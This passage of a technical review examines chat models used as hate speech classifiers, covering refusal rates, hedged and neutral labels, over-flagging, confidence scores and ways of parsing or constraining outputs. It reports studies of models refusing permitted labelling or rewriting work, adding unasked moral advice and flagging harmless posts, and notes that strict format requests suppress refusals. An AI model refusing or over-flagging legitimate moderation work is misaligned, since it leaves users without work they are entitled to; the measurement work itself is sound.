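Refusal rates from other tasks are not a reliable substitute for missing labelling rates, because even the order of the models can change from one task to another. In tests on Wikipedia articles from July to September 2025, *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reported refusal rates of 1.2 percent for GPT-5 and 3.9 percent for GPT-4.1. On H-VLI, GPT-5 refused more than a fifth of the posts and GPT-4.1-mini refused none.

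Rewriting is the task most likely to be confused with classification because it uses the same hateful posts. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to "detoxify" posts while preserving their meaning. Refusal rates ranged from 2.7 percent, for Qwen3 30B on one collection of tweets, to 32.5 percent, for Mixtral on the HateXplain collection. Mixtral refused only 3.7 percent on a third collection, ParaDetox. Im and colleagues suggest that HateXplain led to more refusals because its posts name many more social groups.

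These rates are for rewriting posts, not labelling them. To keep a hateful post's meaning, a model may have to reproduce some of its hostility, which it doesn't have to do when it only labels the post. Im and colleagues also removed neutral posts, whereas a classifier sees mostly harmless ones. And they counted a successful rewrite as a refusal if the model added unnecessary moral advice, though a labelling reply with such advice could still contain a good label.

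The nine models, which include GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B, are also fairly old or small. Models can refuse simpler editing requests too. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), some models refused to edit human-written texts that contained hate speech or other offensive language, and the researchers excluded those cases from their analysis.

The work on rewriting is more useful for showing which groups' posts are most at risk. For each type of target, Im and colleagues calculated a bias ratio:

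*bias ratio = share of refused posts that mention the target ÷ share of all posts that mention it*

A ratio above 1 means posts about the target are overrepresented among refusals. For example, if 10 percent of all posts concerned nationality, a ratio of 1.63 would mean that about 16 percent of refused posts did.

Averaged over the nine models and three English collections, the ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion, 1.36 for political ideology and 0.81 for gender and sex. If labelling followed the same pattern, a platform would lose more labels for attacks on foreigners and religious minorities than for attacks on women. It would also lose labels for many political insults, which most definitions of hate speech exclude.

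The ratios may reflect how toxic the posts are rather than which group they target. Refused posts generally had higher toxicity scores than the collections they came from, and posts about nationality may be harsher than the others. Swearing seems to matter less. Only about 20 percent of the refused HateXplain posts contained a swear word, so a test built around profanity would miss most of them.

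### Language and location

Im and colleagues repeated the rewriting test in five other languages with five of the models. Gemma 2 9B refused more than 40 percent of the Spanish posts, while GPT-4o mini refused 0.44 percent of the Chinese ones. Each language had its own collection of posts, so the gap may reflect the posts as much as the language.

GPT-4o mini refused 11.78 percent of HateXplain posts in English, but only 1.09 percent of the same posts after another model had translated them into Chinese. The translation may have softened some of the insults. Im and colleagues also suspect that models are worse at noticing harmful content in Chinese, in which case fewer refusals would not mean better labels.

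*There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, by Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, studied language and location on a much larger scale. The paper, presented at a security conference in February 2026, collected more than 700,000 replies from 15 models to sensitive statements in 13 languages. Queries to online models were sent from locations in 12 countries. The paper separated "hard moderation" (outright refusal) from "soft moderation", which includes evasive answers, heavy disclaimers and ethical objections.

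Across all topics, the models moderated 33.8 percent of replies in Zulu, 27.6 percent in German and 22.4 percent in Portuguese. German had the highest rate of outright refusals, at 13.3 percent, and Zulu had the most soft moderation. Lipphardt and colleagues suggest that models respond more cautiously in Zulu because they have seen little of it in training.

The evidence on location is weaker. Queries from Russia had the highest moderation rate, 33.0 percent, compared with an average of 29.8 percent. But the OpenAI and Google models were unavailable there, so the only online models in the Russian figure were DeepSeek, Grok 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest overall moderation rate of any model, which could explain some or all of the difference.

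Comparing the same model across countries avoids this problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated more than half of its replies to statements about German politics when the queries came from India, compared with about 35 percent when they came from Germany and about 29 percent from Brazil. But the researchers did not repeat each query to measure random variation, and some of the sampled statements could differ between locations.

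These numbers don't come from a labelling task either, because the prompt asked the model to respond to a statement. A reply that argued against a hateful statement could therefore count as soft moderation. For hate speech, 8.5 percent of replies were outright refusals and 52.5 percent showed soft moderation. Many of the latter may have been reasonable answers to someone expressing a hateful opinion.

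*SomaliBench Eval* offers a little evidence on whether language affects blocking in a labelling task. Of the 34 blocked judgements, 22 were of replies to Somali prompts and 12 were of replies to English ones. But a person could not classify 17 of the Somali replies as either compliance or refusal, so confusing text may have contributed to the blocks as much as the language did.

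## Hedged answers and over-flagging

A model that answers can still distort the result. It may give both labels, choose a neutral label for a post that plainly takes a side, or flag a harmless post because it names a sensitive group or contains a swear word. It may also report similar confidence whether its label is right or wrong. Safety tuning could cause all of these problems, but so could the text a model learned from or the wording of the prompt, and few experiments separate the three.

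### Giving both labels

Suppose a model is asked to classify the post "My new neighbours are Polish and they never say hello", and it replies that the post could be hateful but is probably not hateful. A person would read the reply as a weak "not hateful". Code that takes the first label it finds would record "hateful", while code that takes the last would record "not hateful". The Dolly models in the study by Dönmez and colleagues often failed in this way.

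Some parsing rules hide hedged answers. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) tested three small open models on tweets, and one version of its prompt let them reason briefly before answering. If the last line contained no valid label, the code used the last label mentioned anywhere in the reply. This rule keeps more data, but the final scores don't show how often a model hedged.

A prompt can also forbid hedging, for example by asking for the single best label even when the model is unsure. This removes the second label but not the uncertainty, and the post may really be ambiguous. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared three models' labels with those of human annotators on four datasets. Disagreement among the annotators was the strongest predictor of how well a model agreed with them. The study didn't measure hedging, but it suggests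 that ambiguity in the posts, rather than safety tuning, could explain some hedges.

### Choosing a neutral label

When the labels include a middle option, a model can avoid a judgement and still give a valid label. If the options are "hostile", "neutral" and "welcoming", it might choose "neutral" for "Funny how the village went downhill once they moved in".

The best-known study of this problem is *A bias towards neutrality?* (Rogers and Zhang, 2025). In an earlier project, GPT-3.5 had sorted posts about the war in Ukraine from Weibo, a Chinese social network, into pro-Russian, pro-Ukrainian and neutral. Experts who checked the results moved many posts from neutral to pro-Russian. Rogers and Zhang followed up by investigating whether safety tuning had caused the neutral labels.

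Rogers and Zhang compared four models whose safety behaviour they could rank from an earlier project's results. That project had given the models unfinished questions about more than 170 social groups, such as "Why are older men", to see whether they would complete them with stereotypes. Llama-2 refused most often, followed by Mistral-7b, Qwen-1.5 and Falcon-7b. When Rogers and Zhang gave all four the Weibo posts and the original prompt, every model labelled most posts neutral, whereas the experts had labelled most of them pro-Russian. The models ranked in the same order for how often they chose neutral, with Llama-2 first. Rogers and Zhang concluded that models with more bias mitigation tend to give more neutral labels.

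The study doesn't isolate the effect of safety tuning. Its models come from four companies and also differ in pretraining data and instruction tuning, and it included no version of any model without safety tuning. Two unrelated rankings of four models would match by chance one time in 24, so the match is weak but not negligible evidence. The sizes of the gaps are harder to reconcile with the theory. Falcon readily completed stereotypes that Llama-2 refused to complete, yet it used the neutral label almost as often as Llama-2 did.

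The prompt may explain much of what the models had in common. Its labels included "neutral", described as covering factual updates that assign no blame. The models also had to write an English summary of at most 20 words and then give the stance of the narrative. A short summary can lose the sarcasm or selective emphasis that reveals a post's stance. One summary mentioned only Hungary's refusal to support sanctions on Russian nuclear energy, which sounds neutral by itself.

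A model that gives fewer neutral labels is also not necessarily more accurate. Rogers and Zhang print all four models' labels for five posts that the experts considered pro-Russian. Llama-2 called three of them neutral and labelled the other two correctly. Falcon called only two neutral, but it labelled two others pro-Ukrainian and only one correctly.

Kotte found a similar pattern in English. Of 280 tweets about abortion, 67.5 percent opposed it. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B each put the figure at 43.9 percent, and Zephyr-7B put it at 27.9 percent, largely because the models labelled too many tweets as taking no side.

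Kotte also tried a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the request) that described the model as deeply committed to safety and to avoiding harm. Mistral's estimate fell to 37.1 percent and Zephyr's to 25.0, but Qwen's rose to 46.1, so the safety language had no consistent effect. This is weak evidence about safety tuning itself, and Kotte notes that the three models differ in too many ways to identify a cause.

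Neither study tests hate speech detection with a neutral option, and all seven models are small and date from 2023 or 2024. In a hate speech detection test from the same period, by contrast, two of the three models chose "hateful" more often when the permitted answers were "hateful" and "neutral" than with any other form of the question.

### Over-flagging in 2024

*Don't Go To Extremes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) tested LLaMA-2-7b, Mixtral-8x7b and GPT-3.5 Turbo, all now obsolete, on implicit hate speech. Over-flagging would mean, for example, labelling the post "The mosque on Mill Road is holding a bake sale" hateful because it mentions a mosque.

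The researchers drew posts from three collections: 1,200 from Latent Hatred, 1,200 from SBIC and 260 from ToxiGen. They removed posts containing swear words and kept equal numbers of hateful and harmless ones. They then asked for the label in five ways, each time with six worked examples in the prompt. Because half the posts were hateful, the precision and recall they report imply a false positive rate for each model. These are the rates on Latent Hatred:

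| Form of the question | LLaMA-2-7b | Mixtral-8x7b | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer yes or no | 46% | 61% | 20% |
| Choose A (yes) or B (no) | 43% | 93% | 32% |
| Fill a blank with "hateful" or "neutral" | 63% | 99% | 25% |
| Answer, then explain | 33% | 51% | 26% |
| Answer, then name the target | 56% | 53% | 22% |

LLaMA-2 and Mixtral leaned towards answering "hateful" with nearly every form of the question. GPT-3.5 also flagged many harmless posts, but it missed 24 to 37 percent of the hateful ones, so its errors did not lean towards "hateful".

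Zhang and colleagues blame over-flagging on mentions of sensitive groups and topics. Their example of a harmless post is a news headline about vandals targeting the home of black women in Maryland, which reports hostility without expressing any. They point out that the models did much better on ToxiGen, where the harmless posts are blander. But one of their bland examples mentions Muslims, and the datasets differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that the group names caused the errors.

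Changing the form of the question nearly doubled LLaMA-2's false positive rate on the same posts. When asked to choose A or B, Mixtral labelled every SBIC post hateful, but on ToxiGen it caught only 16 percent of the hateful posts and flagged none of the harmless ones. General caution about sensitive groups would not produce both results.

### The effect of the prompt

Later tests of small models also found both false flags and missed hate speech. On 500 tweets, 43 percent of them hateful, Kotte found that Mistral-7B flagged 60.4 percent of the non-hateful tweets as hateful and Qwen2.5-7B flagged 53.3 percent. Zephyr flagged 23.9 percent and missed 31.6 percent of the hateful ones. These errors cancelled out, so Zephyr's estimate of the hateful share was exactly 43.0 percent, and a researcher who checked only that figure would have thought the labels were accurate.

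With the safety-minded system prompt, all three models labelled a slightly smaller share of tweets hateful, and Mistral's share fell from 75.2 to 70.0 percent. If a heightened concern for safety caused over-flagging, the prompt should have raised these shares. Kotte's prompt contained no definition of hate speech, so the models may have flagged some tweets under a broader definition than the one used for the correct labels.

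*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured how much answer layout matters. Each model chose between (A) flagging the content as unsafe and (B) not flagging it, on about 200 items from each of seven test sets. On ToxiGen, which consists of statements about social groups, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 94 percent of the harmless items. One described coming out to one's parents as hard but freeing. OLMo-2-7B flagged 1 percent of the harmless items but missed 72 percent of the harmful ones, including a statement that disabled children should be kept out of public schools.

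Hu then swapped the letters, so that (B) meant "flag". On XSTest's harmless but dangerous-sounding questions, Llama's false positive rate fell from 97 to 33 percent. Rewording the instructions alone lowered it to 49 percent. Much of this model's apparent excessive caution was therefore a response to the format, although 33 percent is still high. Hu did not repeat the swap on ToxiGen.

A version of Llama-3.1-8B further trained to reason before answering flagged 16.5 percent of harmless items across the seven sets, compared with 84.8 percent for the ordinary chat version. The reasoning version also wrote out its reasoning before answering, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of that extra step.

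GPT-5.4-mini, the newest model Hu tested, had the opposite problem, missing 19.4 percent of the harmful items and flagging 9.7 percent of the harmless ones. These figures are averages over the seven sets, most of which cover other kinds of unsafe content, so they are only a rough guide to hate speech.

### Group names in newer models

The cleanest way to test whether a group's name causes over-flagging is to change only the name. If a model flags a sentence about Muslims but not the same sentence about women, the name must have made the difference. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) ran this test in September 2026 on DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. It used the 421 HateCheck templates that cover all seven groups, 96 of which are harmless.

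Group names caused little over-flagging. GLM flagged 10.4 percent of harmless posts about Black people and at most 3.6 percent of those about any other group, but the excess shrank to 3.6 percentage points among posts built from identical templates. Most of the rest of the gap came from posts with no counterpart for some other groups, and eight of GLM's 13 false positives about Black people contained reclaimed slurs.

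The models still mislabel harder kinds of harmless post. MiniMax mislabelled 27 of 173 posts that quote hate to oppose it, and in its explanations it sometimes identified the quotation but still condemned the words. All four models mislabelled the same 26 posts, 24 of which were abuse of individuals or of unprotected targets, such as "You are human garbage." Those 24 errors have more to do with the definition of hate speech than with sensitivity to groups.

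Group names had a larger effect on missed hate. Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 labelled "I really can't stand trans people like you" hateful, but described the same sentence about women as personal dislike of one individual.

Adding HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, didn't reliably close the gap. The gap narrowed to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, but these changes were small enough to be due to chance. With the definition added, Hy4's excess misses for immigrants also rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and it gave explanations that cited the definition's omission of immigration status.

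Safety tuning probably doesn't explain the gap, because purpose-built classifiers missed hate against women in the same way in 2021, before chat models came into use. Classifiers can also over-flag without safety tuning. Becker and colleagues found that Perspective, a purpose-built classifier, correctly flagged 87 texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508, including one that called gay people awesome. A classifier can learn to associate a group's name with abuse because the two often appear together in its training data, and a chat model could learn the same association from its pretraining text.

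The four newer models all scored above 95 percent on HateCheck when Wang and Song weighted hateful and harmless posts equally. But HateCheck's posts are short and simple, and some may have been in the models' training data because the test has been public for years. All four models also come from Chinese companies. The results show that models can avoid over-flagging posts for naming a group, but they don't show that all current models do.

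### Profanity as a misleading cue

A swear word can mislead a model just as a group's name can. A model that has learned to associate swearing with hate may flag "This bloody printer has jammed again", even though it insults nobody.

In *Profanity as a cue*, Ye, Song and colleagues (2026) divided HateCheck into four sets by whether a post was hateful and whether it contained profanity. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and two sizes of Qwen 3. In one experiment they replaced each swear word with a blank marker, and in another they added a swear word, not aimed at anyone, to the end of a clean sentence.

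Adding profanity to harmless sentences made all four models flag many more of them, especially the larger models. Adding it to hateful sentences changed little. Removing profanity from harmless sentences eliminated nearly all the false positives, which is good evidence that the swear words had caused them.

Removing profanity from hateful sentences made the models miss more of them, but this result is harder to interpret because the words removed included slurs, and a sentence without its slur may no longer be hateful. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that removing the words sometimes changed the correct label.

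The four models were also tested on REACT, a collection of posts in several languages. Without examples in the prompt, they wrongly flagged 2 to 3 percent of harmless posts without profanity and 8 to 23 percent of those with it. They missed 23 to 43 percent of hateful posts without profanity, so they made more errors on these than on harmless posts with profanity. People also found the harmless profane posts harder to judge, with pairs of annotators agreeing on 86 percent of them, compared with 96 percent of the harmless posts without profanity.

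Ye and colleagues report that asking models to reason first often made them more sensitive to profanity. But the reasoning prompt included an instruction to check for profanity or offensive language before deciding whether the text was hateful. That instruction may itself have increased the models' sensitivity, so the cause is again hard to identify.

Llama Guard 3, a model trained for moderation, was the least affected by profanity on HateCheck. Safety training can therefore reduce wrongful flagging of harmless profanity as well as cause it, depending on the training examples. Llama Guard did not keep this advantage on REACT, where it wrongly flagged 23 percent of the harmless profane posts.

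The results for Llama 3.1 8B are the clearest sign of how much the set-up matters. In Hu's test, it flagged 94 percent of harmless statements about social groups. When Ye and colleagues asked the same model for a hate speech label, it flagged 2 percent of REACT's harmless posts without profanity. The prompts and texts both differed, but the model was the same, so safety tuning can't explain the gap.

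### Confidence that carries no information

A developer can prompt a model for a confidence score with each label and send the low-scoring cases to a person. This fails if the scores hardly vary. A model might give a score of 80 percent both when it correctly labels "Happy Diwali to everyone on our street" as not hateful and when it wrongly gives a cruel joke about an accent the same label.

Researchers can measure a model's confidence from the confidence it states in writing or from the probability it assigns to every possible next token before producing one. If a model gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1 and answers "yes", the token probability of its answer is 90 percent, even if it then states a different confidence.

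Researchers judge these figures in two ways. One is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

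Calibration error measures whether the figures can be taken literally. The researcher sorts answers into groups with similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

*calibration error = sum over all groups of (share of answers in the group × gap between its accuracy and its average confidence)*

If a model is 90 percent confident in every answer and right 70 percent of the time, its calibration error is 0.2. If its confidence were 70 percent instead, the error would be zero, but the AUROC would still be only 0.5, so its confidence would not help identify which answers are wrong.

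LLaMA-2-7b came fairly close to this in the study by Zhang and colleagues:

| Posts | Source of confidence | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Hatred | Stated by the model | 0.565 | 0.081 |
| Latent Hatred | Token probability | 0.637 | 0.154 |
| ToxiGen | Stated by the model | 0.769 | 0.181 |
| ToxiGen | Token probability | 0.889 | 0.041 |

Token probability separated right answers from wrong ones better on both collections, and the same was true of the other two models. On Latent Hatred, however, even an AUROC of 0.637 means that when a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the wrong one had the higher confidence more than a third of the time. Mixtral's stated confidence had an AUROC of about 0.5 on all three collections, so it separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as chance.

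Stated confidence looked better calibrated on Latent Hatred only because it stayed between 70 and 80 percent, near the model's accuracy there. On ToxiGen, where the model was right about 92 percent of the time, its stated confidence was too low. The prompt may have caused this narrow range. Its six worked examples gave confidence figures of 60, 70, 90, 70, 60 and 90 percent, which average 73, and the model may have copied them.

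Hu found the same split in six open models. Stated confidence was better calibrated in every one, while token probability was better at ranking errors. Token probabilities were too high in all six, but a developer can correct this with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of the two answers by a constant chosen on labelled examples. For Mistral-7B the constant was about 5.7, which lowers a probability of 99 percent to about 69 percent. Scaling cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, but it can't change any label or the order of the answers, so it doesn't help a developer decide which posts to send for review.

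Reviewing a model's least confident answers is more useful when its mistakes are concentrated there. When Hu set aside the least confident half of Gemma-2-9B's answers, the error rate fell from 17.3 percent to 8.4 percent on the rest. For OLMo-2-7B, it fell only from 32.2 to 24.7 percent, because the model was confident in many of its wrong answers.

Stated confidence is more informative in some newer models. On HateCheck, Wang and Song measured an AUROC of 0.925 for GLM and 0.904 for DeepSeek, though HateCheck's posts are easier to classify than those in Latent Hatred. MiniMax scored 0.778, and it stated a confidence of at least 0.9 for 84 percent of its wrong answers. None of these studies compared a model's confidence before and after safety tuning, so they can't show whether the tuning is responsible. For some models, developers have only the stated confidence to use. OpenAI's API, for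 example, does not return token probabilities for GPT-5.4-mini.

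## Turning the model's output into yes or no

A developer who asks a chat model "Is this post hateful?" can get a label by parsing its free-text reply, restricting its output to the permitted labels, or comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token. The choice of method matters most when the model is likely to refuse.

| Method | What it needs | What it returns | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
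| Parse free text | Only the model's reply | A label, or a reply with no usable label | The code misreads the reply |
| Restrict the output | Control over which tokens the model can output | Always a permitted label | A refusal turns into a label |
| Compare "yes" and "no" | The probabilities of possible next tokens | A score from 0 to 1 | The first token may not be the answer |

### Parsing free text

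Parsing a model's reply works with any model and keeps refusals visible. It is also fairly easy for ordinary topics. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, ran 11 open models on five classification tasks, such as sorting customer requests and rating film reviews. Their code searched for the longest label first, so that it would not find "positive" inside "very positive". The code couldn't read 0.22 percent of outputs from the smallest Gemma 4 model and 0.01 percent from the largest.

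Replies to sensitive questions can be much harder to parse. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) collected chat models' replies to survey questions about public issues. String matching identified the chosen option, or the refusal, in only 55 percent of replies. A small model identified it in 35 percent when simply asked to read the replies. After training on 80 hand-labelled replies, the small model reached 96 percent, and with 1,000 it reached 99 percent. The chat models in that study are obsolete, and newer ones keep to a requested format more often, but labelling a few dozen replies by hand is still a quick way to find out whether a parser works.

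### Recognising refusals

The easiest way to find refusals is to search the replies for stock phrases. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) did this in *Defensive Refusal Bias* for 2,390 conversations from a student cybersecurity competition. Their list covered statements of inability, apologies, references to policy and warnings about misuse. Three of the researchers then labelled 200 replies by hand. The phrase search agreed with the majority of them on 80 percent of these replies, but it marked 50 percent as refusals, while the human labellers marked 35 percent.

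Those figures imply that the search missed about five refusals and wrongly marked about 35 of the 200 replies as refusals, which is roughly a third of the replies it marked. That share could be different in the full collection, where the search marked only 12.2 percent of replies.

The list included the phrase "potentially harmful", which would often cause errors in hate speech detection. For example, "Yes, the post repeats a potentially harmful stereotype" is a good answer, but the search would count it as a refusal.

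Phrase lists miss refusals too. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used the opening "I can't" as a sign of refusal in a small Llama model, and it covered about 88 percent of the model's refusals. This phrase needs two entries, because the apostrophe can be straight or curly. A list that works for one model may fail on another, since the newest models rarely apologise when they refuse.

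The alternative is to have a second model judge each reply. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models survey questions about values in the Middle East and North Africa. They searched the replies for refusal phrases and also had a judge model, Gemma-3-4B, assess them. Three people then checked 500 replies that the judge had labelled refusals and found that 136 (27.2 percent) contained a real answer.

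A rule-based screen reproduced most of these decisions. People confirmed 123 of the 138 replies that it marked as probable answers, and disputed none of the 345 that it marked as clear refusals. When the researchers ran the screen on all 218,901 judge-labelled refusals, it marked 36.5 percent as probable answers, compared with 27.6 percent in the sample, so the sample may have contained a different mix of models. Since people checked only replies that the judge had called refusals, the study doesn't show how many refusals the judge missed.

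Many of the mislabelled replies contained both a refusal and an answer, such as a disclaimer that the model had no data on the question, followed by a number in case it had to guess. The equivalent in hate speech detection is "I can't know what the writer meant, but I would call this hateful." These labelling errors can distort comparisons between models. One wordy model, FANAR-1.9B, appeared to refuse sensitive questions 20.5 percentage points more often than harmless ones, but the gap shrank to 1.9 points after correction.

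The results also depend on what the judge model is asked. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* had models rewrite social media posts, and found that a judge model worked better than phrase matching. It asked the judge whether each reply could itself be a post, even if the reply moralised. For a labelling task, a similar question would be whether the reply gives exactly one permitted label as its answer. A "no" doesn't necessarily mean the model refused. The study counted empty and garbled replies as refusals, so gpt-oss-20b's refusal rate of 8.89 percent, against less than 2 percent for the other eight models, may include technical failures.

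### Restricting the output

Constrained decoding makes a model choose from a set of permitted labels. At each step, software blocks every token that can't continue one of those labels and rescales the probabilities of the rest to add up to 1. Developers running an open model can add this software themselves, and some providers offer a version that makes every reply fit a template in JSON, a common data format.

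The result always contains a permitted label, even if the model would otherwise have refused, so a score based only on these labels will show no refusals.

Enforcing a fixed format blocks other tokens, while asking for one changes the prompt and therefore the model's probabilities. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B refused in about 10 percent of its free replies to sensitive questions and Qwen3-8B in about 1 percent. Both almost never refused when the prompt asked for only the letter of an option, even though no tokens were blocked. The models also picked the right option about as often on questions they had tended to refuse as on the others. A strict format request may therefore recover usable labels in a labelling task, but a low refusal rate under one prompt may not hold under a looser one.

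### Do restricted formats change accuracy?

Recent studies disagree about whether and why structured formats make answers worse. *The Format Tax* (2026) compared free and structured answers from ten models on mathematics, science, logic puzzles and writing. Most of the open models lost accuracy with a structured format whether or not software enforced it, so the paper attributes the loss to the prompt. Recent closed models appeared to lose little or nothing.

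*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) instead attributes the loss in performance to enforcing the format. Across three open models, asking for JSON changed scores by anywhere from +5.7 to −3.4 points. Enforcing it then lowered scores by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that many earlier comparisons were unfair because the free and restricted versions used different prompts or formats. They offer a proof that restriction can't hurt when these are the same. For a fixed prompt and line of reasoning, the probability of an answer after restriction is

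*P(answer, restricted) = P(answer, free) / Z*

where Z is the total probability of the permitted tokens, multiplied over the steps of the answer. Z is at most 1, so a correct answer can only become more likely, provided that the permitted outputs include it. In their tests on 11 open models, restricted decoding matched or beat free decoding. For example, when six Qwen models worked on a word puzzle and another model extracted the answer from their reasoning, restricting the extracted answer raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points.

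In the proof, a refusal counts as a wrong answer. But a moderator may prefer no label to a wrong one, and dividing by Z makes the wrong label more likely as well as the right one.

Cook and Song's results are probably the most relevant to hate speech detection, because their models only had to choose a label. Averaged over nine models, accuracy was 72.4 percent with free text and 72.3 percent with restricted text. With JSON, it fell from 72.3 to 71.5 percent. Restriction therefore seems to lower accuracy only slightly on average for short labels, though none of these studies tested hate speech, and the result for Llama-3.1-8B is a reason to check each model. Cook and Song note that restriction can force a choice between tokens to which a model assigns extremely low probability. This also happens when the model would otherwise have refused.

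### Comparing "yes" and "no"

The third method uses the token probabilities directly. If p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities that the next token is "yes" or "no", the normalised score is

*s = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))*

and the label mass is

*m = p(yes) + p(no)*

The score measures how strongly the model prefers "yes" to "no", while the label mass measures how likely it is to give either answer. Two posts can have the same score for very different reasons:

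| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| p(yes) | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| p(no) | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Probability of a word that begins a refusal | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| Score s | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Label mass m | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Most likely written reply | A refusal | "Yes" |
| Restricted output | "Yes" | "Yes" |

A developer who saw only the score or only the restricted output would treat the two posts alike, but the label mass shows that the model was about to refuse to label post A. If the model sampled tokens according to their probabilities, restriction would raise the chance of a "yes" on post A from 6 to 75 percent and of a "no" from 2 to 25 percent. Both labels, including the wrong one, would become more than ten times as likely.

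Label mass can be low even when the model isn't refusing. The model may be about to write "The post is hateful", or to put its answer in bold, in which case the probability goes to "The" or to an asterisk. Looking for refusal words helps only partly, because nearly all of the refusals that Epifantsev and colleagues collected from Llama-3.1-8B began with "I", as does an answer like "I would call this hateful." For posts with low label mass, the safest check is to let the model write its full reply and read it.

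The score for post A may still contain information. When models refused a question, Zahraei and colleagues calculated the implied answer from the first-token probabilities. On the 29 most sensitive questions, these implied answers were slightly closer to real survey results than the answers the models gave freely (0.718 against 0.690, where 1 is a perfect match). The difference disappeared on a broader set of 222 questions, and the implied answers to individual questions were unstable. A low-mass score might therefore help decide which posts a person should review first, but it is weak grounds for removing a post.

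### Choosing a threshold

A developer picks a threshold *t* and labels a post hateful when its score *s* is at least *t*. The obvious choice is 0.5, which gives each post the more likely label. A lower threshold catches more hate and wrongly flags more harmless posts.

If the scores were accurate probabilities, the best threshold would depend only on the cost of each error:

*t = cost of a false flag / (cost of a false flag + cost of a miss)*

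If missing a hateful post is three times as bad as flagging a harmless one, the threshold for flagging a post is 1 / (1 + 3), or 0.25. Raw scores are rarely accurate enough for this formula, so choosing the threshold on a set of labelled posts and measuring the results on a different set is safer.

The best threshold may be far from the middle of the scale, because instruction-tuned models tend to concentrate their probability on one token. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 4 31B gave its preferred first token an average probability of 0.995 on a set of maths problems. If a model's probabilities are as concentrated when it classifies hate speech, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 will change almost none of the labels. Log-odds, ln(p(yes) / p(no)), make differences at the extremes easier to see. Scores of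 0.99 and 0.999 look much the same, but their log-odds are 4.6 and 6.9.

The developer needs a separate threshold for label mass and treats posts that fall below it as unlabelled. There is no standard value, but the developer can choose one by sorting some test posts by label mass, reading the model's replies, and finding the level below which refusals become common.

### Variants of the label words

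A model's vocabulary usually has separate tokens for "yes", "Yes" and each of these with a space in front. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) handles this by adding up the probabilities of such variants. Leaving some out can change the label. Suppose a model gives these probabilities:

| | No space | Leading space | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
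| No | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.42 |

Using only the tokens without a space gives a score of 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43, and a label of "no". Using all four tokens gives 0.52 / 0.94, or 0.55, and a label of "yes". The label mass also rises from 0.70 to 0.94, so leaving out the tokens with a space would make the model look more evasive than it is.

Longer labels cause a different problem because two of them may start with the same token. For example, "hateful towards women" and "hateful towards migrants" differ only at the third word. Cook and Song tested a method that compares the possible tokens at each point where the labels diverge, then multiplies the results along the path to each label. For "yes" and "no", which diverge at the first token, this is the same as the score *s*.

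Replacing the labels with single letters also avoids the problem, but it lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points on average in their tests. Some of those tasks had more than 70 labels, so the loss may be smaller with two labels. But "yes" and "no" are already short, so there is little reason to use letters.

### Reversing the question

Some models favour "yes" or "no" whatever the question is. A developer can detect this by also asking the opposite question, so that "yes" means harmless. Suppose a model gives "yes" a score of 0.75 when asked "Is this post hateful?" and 0.60 when asked "Is this post free of hate?" The answers contradict each other, and the model seems to lean towards "yes".

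If the lean adds the same amount to the log-odds of "yes" both times, subtracting one from the other removes it:

*corrected log-odds of hateful = (log-odds of "yes" to the first question − log-odds of "yes" to the second) / 2*

Here that is (1.10 − 0.41) / 2, or about 0.35, which corresponds to a score of 0.59. The post is still classified as hateful, but only narrowly. The correction fails if the model misreads the reversed question, for example by overlooking a "not", so the wording should be simple.

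A model that answers "no" to both questions may be using "no" to refuse. The work on separate harmfulness and refusal signals raises this possibility. Label mass would not reveal such a refusal, because "no" is a permitted label.

Reversing the answer scale can also shift scores considerably. Zahraei and colleagues did this with their 29 most sensitive questions for one model, Tulu-3-8B-DPO. After they converted the results back to the original scale, the accuracy measure, which runs from 0 to 1, had moved by 0.147 on average and by more than 0.05 on 65 percent of the questions. The shifts went in both directions, so a single correction for all posts would not have removed them.

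### Does the first token match the written answer?

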